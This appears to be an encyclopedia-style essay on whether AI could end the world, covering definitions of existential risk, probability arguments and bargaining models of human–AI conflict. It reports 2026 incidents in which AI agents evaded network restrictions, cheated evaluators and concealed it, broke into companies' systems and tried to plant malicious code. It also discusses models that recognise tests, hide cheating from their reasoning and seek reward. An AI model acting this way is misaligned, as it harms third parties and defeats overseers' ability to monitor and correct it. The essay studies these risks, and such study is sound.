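# Will AI End the World? The Arguments from Political Theory

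## What "the end of the world" means and how AI could bring it about

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will lead to human extinction or to a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some AI researchers and political thinkers take this possibility very seriously, while others reply that the fear rests on mistakes about power, institutions or probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) found that some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report attributes this disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them.

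### Four meanings of the phrase

People who warn that AI could end the world may mean any of four outcomes, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

Extinction is the death of every human being, a demanding standard because the cause has to reach everyone. The clearest example in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) is an asteroid on the scale of the one that wiped out the dinosaurs. Nuclear war could kill people in unprecedented numbers, but experts think it is fairly unlikely to cause extinction. If it did, the cause would probably be ruined land and scarce resources in the years afterwards. Showing that AI could start a nuclear war therefore shows that it could cause an immense number of deaths, but further premises are needed to show that it could cause extinction.

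Humans could permanently lose control to machines and still survive. The novelist Samuel Butler imagined this outcome in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He wrote that machines would become to man what man is to the horse and the dog, and that people would probably live better than before. The machines would keep us because they would need humans to feed and repair them. If that is right, the case for machine supremacy is also a reason to doubt that machines would drive humans extinct.

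The word "permanent" matters because definitions of loss of control differ on how long it must last. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, uses a broad definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It counts any case in which people can no longer dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own, so a loss lasting one afternoon could qualify. Bengio and colleagues also require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

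The collapse of civilisation is the breakdown of the states, industries and supply networks on which modern life depends. In *Existential Risks*, the paper that introduced the concept of existential risk, Bostrom (2002) describes survivors who never regain present levels of technology because their predecessors used up the coal, oil and minerals that were easy to reach. If AI-run cyberattacks permanently shut down every power grid on Earth, the AI systems would lose power too, so this scenario does not support the prediction of a lasting machine government.

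The end of a familiar political order is far more common. Germans saw it in 1933, when the Weimar Republic gave way to dictatorship. Bostrom counts even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as a disaster from which humanity could recover, though it would be horrible and would kill many of the people it persecuted. Showing that AI will ruin parliamentary democracy therefore does not show that it will ruin humanity's prospects for ever. The exception is an order that nobody can ever overturn. Bostrom's list of existential risks includes a stable and repressive world government, and he thinks a small group in control of the first superintelligent machine could establish one.

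An "existential catastrophe" is human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a lasting loss of control over its own affairs. Collapse and tyranny qualify only if humanity never recovers from them. "Catastrophic risk" is a looser term for the chance of very large harm, whether or not it is existential.

### What kind of AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human labour across most of the economy. Usage varies, and *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh 2024) applies the term to AI roughly as intelligent as humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. As of December 2026, the strongest systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they have not replaced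 human labour across most of the economy.

Misalignment means that an AI system's goals conflict with those of its makers or of people in general. A system can have goals in this sense without having feelings or consciousness, as long as it steers towards some result. Vold and Harris repeat a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner scored on how much dirt it cleans up. The robot can score highest by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again, although its designer wanted a clean floor.

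The worry about high-stakes failures comes from instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives an agent reason to seek power, resources and its own survival. Bostrom's standard illustration is a superintelligence with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It bears humans no malice, but it takes the resources they need to live because more resources mean more paperclips. Vold and Harris admit that it is tempting to dismiss such stories as science fiction, and they suggest reading them as toy examples of a broader concern. The full argument that AI could cause human extinction rests on that concern and several further premises.

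### A short history of the idea

Butler ended the 1863 letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing warned that we should expect intelligent machines eventually to "take control". Another mathematician, Irving John Good, described how machines could come to surpass us in a 1965 passage that *Scientific American* reprinted in *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in all such activities could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Yet the abstract of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First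 Ultraintelligent Machine* begins with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Bostrom's 2002 paper ranked a badly programmed superintelligence only fourth among the sudden ways in which intelligent life might go extinct, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. By 2014 he had written a whole book on the subject, *Superintelligence*. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, announced a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta. In November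 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, the same organisation led a follow-up statement that criticised the company for the risks of its AI development. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, count more than 1,000 signatories.

A growing number of people have warned that AI could end the world, but they have not all meant the same thing. Butler expected humans to live in comfortable servitude to machines. The 2023 statement refers to extinction but gives no mechanism, date or probability, so a signature does not show whether the signatory fears a rogue machine, an engineered plague or a war.

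### Four routes to disaster

The easiest route to understand is deliberate misuse, in which someone uses AI to do great harm. The research group AI Impacts, in its *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, gives one reason to expect AI to make this easier. Large projects have always needed the labour of many people, which makes a plan to kill everyone hard to carry out, because most people would refuse to join and many would try to stop it. If AI can do the work, a handful of people may be enough. AI Impacts also notes that the argument doesn't establish how large this effect would be. Vold and Harris add that AI would probably be only one of several steps leading to the harm. For example, a person might use it to invent a deadly airborne virus, which would then do the killing. People could also misuse AI to gain power, as in Bostrom's scenario of a small group that founds an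 unshakeable world government.

An AI system might instead act against people even though no one wants it to. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a severe case: the system has the capabilities to undermine human control, it tends to use them to do so, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. All three were present on a small scale between May and July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) were going through cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI. In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026), the UN panel describes what the agents did without a human directing the individual steps. They got around network restrictions, communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another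 AI company.

The incident shows that misaligned goals, the skill to pursue them and a permissive environment can occur together outside a laboratory. It fell far short of a permanent loss of control, because people stopped it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. That seems the right conclusion to draw from a single halted incident.

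War or racing between states can lead to disaster even if no AI system ever disobeys. Vold and Harris describe several ways this could happen. One is that competition reduces safety. Suppose engineers can install some control mechanism only when a system is nearly finished. The leading team then has to pause. A team far ahead could do so and keep its lead, but in a close race a competitor who skips the step would overtake it. Another is that a government attacks because it believes its adversary is about to gain a decisive technological advantage.

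Nuclear weapons make that second danger worse. Deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, and therefore on submarines the enemy cannot find. If AI-aided surveillance could find them, a state might feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. A mistaken belief that the enemy had such surveillance would create the same pressure.

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human control through many small steps in which AI replaces people, rather than through a single takeover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes this possibility, in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, alongside active resistance by AI systems. AI Impacts reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows. AI systems will become much more competent than people, so people will hand them most decisions, and humans will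 then no longer control the future. AI Impacts also gives the obvious reply that people do not generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at some task. A driver who uses a navigation app, for example, still chooses the destination. The dispute is over whether people would keep control if AI systems chose the goals as well.

Kasirzadeh describes a different slow process, an "accumulative" path in which lesser harms from AI pile up and weaken society until some shock sets off a collapse from which it cannot recover. Gradual disempowerment could happen without such a collapse, while everyday commerce continues.

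One route can also lead to another. A race may push a company to release a barely tested system, which may then act against people. A sceptic therefore can't dismiss the danger by refuting a single route, and believers still have to argue for each route separately.

### Why the question is partly political

Even if engineers could predict exactly how any AI system would behave, we would still not know whether anyone would build the dangerous ones, or whether anyone else could prevent it.

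Misuse depends on who makes powerful systems and who they give access to. With an AI system that acts against people, much depends on whether somebody outside the developer has the authority to halt its work and enough information to know when to do so. In the 2026 incident, for example, agents from one company's tests broke into another company's systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that such failures can cross national borders, and that any one company or government sees too few of them to spot all the patterns. In a race, a government willing to slow down if its rival does still needs some reason to trust that rival. Where people lose control gradually, the officials and managers who hand decisions to AI give up powers they hold on behalf of others.

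Researchers on existential risk were slow to take up these matters. In a Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, Hecker (2018) found that neither history nor political theory was prominent in the field, despite its range of disciplines. Hecker objected that the field treated the future of humanity as a problem of technological optimisation. Optimisation requires a goal, and Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which refers to humanity's "potential", leaves room for bitter disagreement about what that goal should be. In an example from AI Impacts, a utilitarian and a Christian may work together to reduce poverty today. Given vastly more power, the utilitarian might replace human beings with efficient producers of pleasure, and the Christian might devote most of the world's resources to glorifying God. Each might then regard the other's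 success as a catastrophe.

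## The argument that powerful AI would destroy humanity

The core of the argument is short: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, work backwards from these two premises. Humanity survives only if at least one of them is false, so the three philosophers look for ways in which each could turn out false. They find four, which they call survival stories:

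1. A scientific barrier stops AI from ever becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make AI so powerful.
3. Extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy us.
4. Extremely powerful AI systems with dangerous goals exist, but people reliably detect them and shut them down.

A barrier or a ban would make the first premise false. Harmless goals or reliable shutdown would make the second one false.

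Cappelen and colleagues call AI "extremely powerful" if it is capable enough to threaten humanity's survival, and they consider the next few thousand years. They use "destroy" to cover extinction, a human population that stays drastically smaller for thousands of years, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. Their figures are therefore not the chance that everyone dies. The definition excludes a world in which AI systems govern but let people run their private lives, although that too would be an existential catastrophe if it lasted.

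The reversal also shifts the burden of proof to critics, who often dismiss stories of destruction as speculative. If they expect humanity to survive, they must expect something to save it, and the survival stories are speculative too. This shift seems fair as long as critics don't have to pick just one survival story. They can give each story no more than a 50% chance and still conclude that humanity will probably survive, because only one has to come true.

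### The arithmetic

The calculation treats the stories as four layers of protection, so destruction requires every layer to fail. Each chance of failure assumes that the earlier layers have already failed:

P(destruction) = P(no barrier) × P(no ban, given no barrier) × P(harmful goals, given neither) × P(shutdown fails, given all of that)

If each layer fails with probability 0.5, the chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If each fails with probability 0.9, the chance is about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues work through five sample outlooks. The middle columns below give the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

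| Outlook | Barrier | Ban | Harmless goals | Shutdown | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Believer in harmless goals | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

Disagreements about each layer multiply into a much larger disagreement about the chance of destruction. The pessimist gives each layer nine times the chance of failing that the strong optimist does, and so estimates a chance of destruction 6,561 times as high.

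Cappelen and colleagues consider strong optimism unreasonable and put the chance of destruction at 5% or more. If you are 80% confident that a barrier or a ban will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, you leave a 20% chance that it will become so. To keep the total risk below 5%, you must then be more than 75% confident that harmless goals or shutdown would prevent destruction, because 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. They also report a risk of roughly 24% to 81% for someone who gives each of these four ways to survive a chance between 5% and 25%, but the lower end should be 32% (0.75⁴).

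It is easy to put the wrong numbers into this formula. Suppose goals turn out harmful half the time and shutdown fails half the time, but always in the same cases, because an AI system that can fool its trainers can also fool its monitors. The two layers then protect us no better than one. If a barrier and a ban each still have a 50% chance of failing, the chance of destruction is 12.5%, twice the moderate optimist's figure.

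The structure is useful even to the many people who doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on an unprecedented disaster. It divides one dispute into four smaller ones, and the events of 2026 provide evidence on some of them.

### A scientific barrier

Some critics think superintelligence is an incoherent idea, because intelligence consists of many abilities and there is perhaps no single scale on which a machine could be far above us. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the argument doesn't need superintelligence. Millions of AI systems of roughly human ability might be dangerous enough if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. Other critics say that current methods can't produce long-term planning, or that developers will run out of human writing to train on. Those are reasons to expect delay over the next few decades, but a barrier would have to last for thousands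 of years to save humanity.

Recent progress makes an early barrier look less likely. Cappelen and colleagues point to scaling laws, the finding that AI models become predictably more accurate as developers use more computing power. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scores 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has helped solve problems that mathematicians had long left open. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, measures the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete on its own. In 2026 AISI reported that on a narrow set of these tasks, this length had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling was speeding up.

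AI models may be less capable at real work than their high test scores suggest. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. GPT-4, a much older OpenAI model, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam for lawyers. But the exam mostly tests knowledge of the subject, which language models are good at retrieving, and neglects the practical skills that lawyers need. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement and has no single correct answer, so it is hard to turn into a test. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in general, the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work.

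If they are right, AI may stay uneven for a while, performing best on tasks where success is easy to verify. But anyone who claims there is a lasting barrier has to explain why the gap between test scores and useful work should never close. The mathematical results are also limited evidence for the first premise, since proving a theorem gives no control over power stations or armies. Skill at hacking comes closer to giving that kind of control.

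### A ban

A ban would work even if there were no scientific barrier to powerful AI, and it would spare us from having to control dangerous systems. But it would require rival companies and governments to hold back together, and whether they could is much disputed. Cappelen and colleagues focus mostly on what could bring about a ban, and they consider an accident one of the likelier causes.

Small AI accidents are likely but change few minds. A disaster that killed half of humanity would surely persuade the survivors, but it is much less likely, and a slightly larger one would kill everyone. An accident will also persuade people only if they can see that AI caused it and that no simple repair would have prevented it. Accidents with other technologies have had mixed effects. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody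 has banned them. No accident has yet held a technology back for a thousand years.

This reasoning implies that preventing a small disaster can make a larger one more likely. If a safety device stopped an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030, people might see no need for a ban, and ten years later a stronger system could get past the device and destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that we should let accidents happen, but they recommend that safety researchers prepare to use accidents and near misses to build support for a ban.

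A near miss in 2026 shows how hard it would be to achieve a ban. In July, AI agents that AISI was testing tried to attack real people and organisations. By October, AISI was describing the changes it had made to the security of its tests. That was sensible, but Cappelen and colleagues expect this kind of response, in which people find the part that failed and fix it, to hinder a ban.

### Harmless goals

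Humanity could survive AI systems that are neither kind nor wise, as long as they had no reason to destroy us. A system might care only about obscure mathematics, for example, or fly off into space and leave us alone. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that we will get even systems this harmless. Companies want AI workers that promote the company's success, often at other people's expense. Instrumental convergence could bring even a system with an otherwise harmless goal into conflict with people who compete with it for resources or try to control it. If a laboratory built a machine that flew off into space, its engineers would then build one that stayed, because the first would be no use to them.

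The July incident provides some of the best-documented evidence of how current systems behave. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Its technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, covers 122 attempts at two hacking exercises and counts 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and win over its maintainer. These attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

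AISI's own mistakes played a part. Cyber Daily reports that the institute had set up the exercises wrongly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive ideas. The testers had also assumed that models with alignment training didn't need an explicit instruction not to manipulate people. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes AISI as writing that it could not yet say to what extent the agent thought it was in a fictional scenario.

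That uncertainty matters because a model that thinks it is playing a game is less worrying than one that knowingly attacks a stranger. AISI's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), makes it harder to believe that the model thought it was playing a game. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real and unrelated person, the rate of attack did not fall. The same model often called such an attack harmful when asked separately, so a model can say that an action is harmful and still take it.

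Anthropic reached a compatible conclusion when it reviewed cybersecurity incidents involving its models. It found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Such recklessness is what instrumental convergence would look like on a small scale, since the agent does harm as a means to an unrelated end, though neither fault amounts to a wish to rule the world.

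Such behaviour appears to be getting rarer in some tests but not in others. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other leading model in a set of computer tasks chosen to provoke misconduct. In September, AISI found that in its simulations the same model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, because the two organisations tested different situations. Good conduct in one setting is weak evidence of good conduct in another, so it is hard to confirm that a system's goals are harmless before giving it power.

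Training may contribute to the problem. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for output that scores well, so a model could learn to care more about the score than about the people it serves. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. Wanting high scores does not imply wanting to kill people, and a model that wants them has a reason to please humans while humans control the scoring. The worry is that a sufficiently powerful system could take control of the scoring and lose that reason.

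### Detection and shutdown

The last layer has to work when AI is already powerful and has dangerous goals. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it could work for long, because every safety measure relies on something fallible, such as a human reviewer or an off switch, and small risks add up over time. A constant yearly risk of one in a thousand means about a 63% chance of destruction over a thousand years. To keep that chance below 5%, the yearly risk must stay below about one in twenty thousand.

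The calculation assumes that the risk never falls. If the risk began at 1% a year and halved every decade, the total over all future time would be only about 18%. AI could help to reduce it, since better AI can also build better safety tools. Cappelen and colleagues reply that progress will be uneven, so new abilities will sometimes arrive that existing safeguards don't cover, and over thousands of years this will happen many times. They add that developers with a safe system will be tempted to use up the safety margin on a more powerful one. Their pessimism about this story therefore depends on a forecast about whether AI's abilities or its safeguards will usually be ahead, and their argument doesn't settle that.

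They similarly doubt that AI systems will keep one another in check. A stable conflict among several misaligned systems might leave none of them free to destroy us, but the balance between them could shift over thousands of years.

Jordan Taylor of AISI, giving a personal view in May 2026, judged that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehave, but that this could become much harder as the systems improve. One method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, call the method effective but warn that changes in training could undermine it. The method can already miss misbehaviour. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating attempted to cheat, that models did not reliably admit it, and that they often left it out of their written reasoning.

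The July incident is consistent with this. The agents began their unsanctioned activity on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Noticing after three days was soon enough because the attacks failed, but a more capable attacker might have succeeded in less time.

Models have also become good at recognising tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Apollo Research (2026), a laboratory that studies deception by AI, warns that a system that can deceive and knows when people are testing it could appear harmless until they deploy it. Models' ability to recognise tests makes good results less informative, and those results are much of what people now rely on to judge whether a system is safe. The 96%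 figure doesn't show that the model behaved any worse when it thought nobody was watching.

### From misbehaviour to extinction

These findings are good evidence for one part of the second premise, that developers can't yet ensure AI systems keep to the goals and limits people set for them. The problem appears in models from more than one company, on the live internet as well as in simulations, and alignment training has not removed it.

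These tests are poor evidence that AI will cause extinction. As far as anyone can tell, an agent that attacks a software project during an exercise is trying to finish the exercise. To cause extinction, an AI system would need a goal that people's existence obstructs, and would have to keep that goal long enough to act on it. It would also need the means to kill everyone and, if it wanted to go on existing afterwards, a way to keep its machines running without us. None of the tests found any of this. That is only mildly reassuring, because a system too weak to succeed might have no reason to try.

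The findings are relevant to harmless goals and shutdown, but much less so to a permanent scientific barrier or a ban. If the moderate optimist responds by raising the chance of harmful goals from 0.5 to 0.7 and the chance that shutdown fails from 0.5 to 0.6, the risk of destruction rises from 6.25% to 10.5%. That is a large change for anyone who took the first figure seriously, but most of the answer still depends on guesses that no test of a current model can check.

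### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor object to an earlier step in the argument. They accept that AI will keep becoming more capable but deny that capability brings power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans are biologically almost the same as our distant ancestors, but only we can alter the climate, because we have better tools and knowledge. AI is another such tool, so an AI system should be compared with people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which the AI system alone would be more intelligent.

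If they are right, we can prevent a disaster by limiting what AI systems can reach, even if we don't perfect their goals. Engineers already know many ways to do this, such as giving a program access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, or installing circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set threshold. Stock exchanges adopted new circuit breakers after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading seems to have played a part.

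Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly, because companies must turn new methods into products and people must then change how they work. Electricity barely affected measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

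Slow adoption would give people time to notice faults. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it takes the order literally and steals them, its owner will switch it off and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements ruled out an impact that year.

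Narayanan and Kapoor allow that in chess a human partner can do little better than defer to the machine, but they expect few other intellectual tasks to go the same way. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath in 2026 suggests that parts of mathematics may. They could reply that a test score reveals little about useful work. Success is also easy to verify in mathematics, as it is in chess, so the example doesn't show that politics or business will follow.

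A more damaging objection is that AI can be dangerous before it is deployed. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than from developing it, which is why slow adoption reassures them. Yet the AISI incident happened during testing, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems earlier in 2026 during training and tests. Neither incident required a hospital or factory to adopt AI. The paperclip robot's owner would also have trouble if the robot could tell a trial run from a real errand. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an ordinary engineering problem that better AI will help to solve, and they place much of their trust in defences outside the model. They may be right, but then those defences need to cover laboratories as well as customers.

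The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are forecasting different periods. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome over the coming decades, leave out military AI, and say they don't know what comes afterwards. Cappelen and colleagues consider thousands of years. Forty years of slow adoption would greatly help people alive now, but it would barely affect the longer-term calculation unless people used the time to strengthen one of the four layers.

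### Human error and the chances to intervene

Some critics say that the real danger lies in us. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this "argument from human frailty" from remarks in the press:

1. AI poses an existential risk only if people fail in familiar ways, for example through ignorance, recklessness or malice.
2. We can therefore reduce the risk by reducing those failures.
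3. We have good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. So there is little need to devote much effort to scenarios of superintelligence and AI takeover.

The AISI incident is a good case for the first step, since careless test design contributed to it. But it also shows why the conclusion doesn't follow. The testers failed because they misjudged how the models would behave, and they learned this by studying the models. Swoboda and colleagues argue more generally that preventing the relevant errors may require research on the extreme scenarios, if only to learn which errors are relevant. They also doubt the first step, because many researchers could each act reasonably and still produce something dangerous together. A defender can call that a human failure too, but if every technological disaster counts as human failure, the first step is trivially true and doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

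A more hopeful argument is that people will have many opportunities to prevent AI from destroying humanity. They can decline to build a superintelligence, refuse it control of weapons, keep the economy from being fully automated, and turn the machine off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent and all-powerful computer is "don't build one." Blake Richards and colleagues, in an article that Swoboda and colleagues discuss, add that a superintelligence would depend on humans for electricity and chips, so it would want to preserve us much as we want to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. Samuel Butler had the same thought in 1863.

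Swoboda and colleagues reply that most of these checkpoints come too late. A superintelligence would by definition outdo people at planning and persuasion. It would expect people to try to shut it down and would prepare for that, and it could gain access to weapons that nobody had given it. The earlier checkpoint, before anyone builds such a system, is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. In 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause training their largest models for six months, and none did.

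The reply about late checkpoints is weaker than it looks because it assumes, by definition, that a superintelligence has extraordinary powers of persuasion and intrusion, and then concludes that people would lose. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that such a system is possible. They predict that AI will never be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. A definition can't settle this disagreement, though experiments on persuasion could help. Even if a system did outwit people, it would still need electricity, and people or machines to repair the power lines.

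### What the literature leaves out

That practical question receives little attention. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, looking for unstated assumptions. They found that almost none discussed the material and political conditions on which AI depends, including chips, data centres, investment and ownership. Most treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply grow. Many measured its progress by contests with humans, and a considerable number expected it to become conscious or self-aware without explaining how. They also found many calculations of the date and likelihood of catastrophe, which in their view make guesses seem precise.

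Some of these criticisms miss the argument in *AI Survival Stories*. The argument doesn't require a conscious machine, and the paper discusses competition between developers and controlling AI through the supply of chips. Its table of probabilities is easier to criticise, since a figure such as 47.88% implies far more knowledge than anyone has. Unexamined assumptions are a reason to doubt an argument, but they don't show that its conclusion is false. Bareis and colleagues go further when they call the scenarios "wishful worries" that policymakers need not prioritise. They gathered their papers in September 2024, so none of them covers the incidents of 2026.

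Their complaint about material conditions exposes a real gap in the second premise. An AI system that destroyed humanity this year would soon lose its electricity and could no longer pursue the goal that led it to act. To survive without us, it would first need robots that could run mines, power stations and chip factories without people. People would have to build much of that equipment, or let AI systems build it. This would take years, and each side could see what the other was doing. During that time, an AI system with its own goals would have reasons to trade and bargain with people as well as to fight them.

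## Whether humans and AI systems would go to war

An AI system that still needed people to run its power stations would have something to lose by attacking humans. Parties with something to lose from a fight usually settle. Countries quarrel over fishing grounds and companies over patents, but very few of these quarrels turn violent. So even if AI systems come to have goals that conflict with ours, anyone who predicts a war has to explain why the two sides would fail to reach a deal.

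### Hobbes's state of nature

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gave the classic explanation of war under anarchy, the absence of a common authority able to enforce agreements. He called anarchy between persons the state of nature and argued that it would be a state of war. Competition would lead people to attack others to take what they have. Distrust would lead them to strike first, because waiting for a dangerous neighbour to attack is riskier. Concern for their reputation would lead them to fight over slights, because a person who seems weak attracts attackers.

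Distrust is the most interesting of these causes because it can lead peaceful people to fight. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) point out in *Causes of War*, a survey of economic models of conflict, that Hobbes thought most people would stay peaceful if they could be sure that others would. He was therefore not describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. But people can't be sure that others will stay peaceful, because some are wicked and nobody can tell which. If striking first brings an advantage, fear can spread. The peaceful people with the least to lose by fighting attack first, for fear of the wicked few. That gives slightly more reluctant people a reason to attack, and so on, until everyone is fighting even though hardly anyone wanted a war.

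The argument depends on rough equality of power. Hobbes observed that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining with others, so everyone has reason to fear everyone else. A much stronger side has no need to strike first, just as a farmer has no need to strike first against his sheep. Hobbes wrote that anyone with irresistible power would naturally have dominion over all men.

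Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, call the present legal position of AI a state of nature, because the law protects only the human side. A company owns its AI system and may delete or retrain it at will. No court would enforce a promise made to the system, and if it resisted its owner, the police would help the owner. The label seems fair, even though AI systems operate inside states that have courts and police. Whether humans and AI systems could also be roughly equal depends on how capable AI systems become.

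### The bargaining model

Frightened parties can still make deals. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon argued that war is puzzling because it destroys things both sides want, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans. He assumes that both sides act rationally, so any war he predicts could happen without either side making a mistake.

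Suppose that sides A and B dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the winner takes everything, and the war destroys a share d of the pot. War is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. A settlement that gives A the share s is at least as good as war for both sides if

p(1 − d) ≤ s ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from war, so both do at least as well under any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. The range is always as wide as d, the share that war would destroy, however lopsided the contest is. If A has only a 10% chance of winning, the range is 0.08 to 0.28.

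Goldstein takes two explanations of war from the literature on this model. The sides may disagree about who would win, or they may face a commitment problem, in which both would gain from a deal but cannot trust each other to keep it.

### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.8, while B thinks A's chance is 0.3. A now demands at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. B expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from fighting, so it will concede at most 0.44. No deal satisfies both, so they fight, even though at least one of them has misjudged the odds.

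The formula implies that the range vanishes when A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of it by more than d/(1 − d). A gap of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause a war if war would destroy a fifth of the pot, but no gap is large enough if war would destroy half. Disagreement is therefore most dangerous when both sides expect war to destroy little. This would be the case if an AI system hoped to seize the power grid intact and a government hoped to switch off the system's servers overnight.

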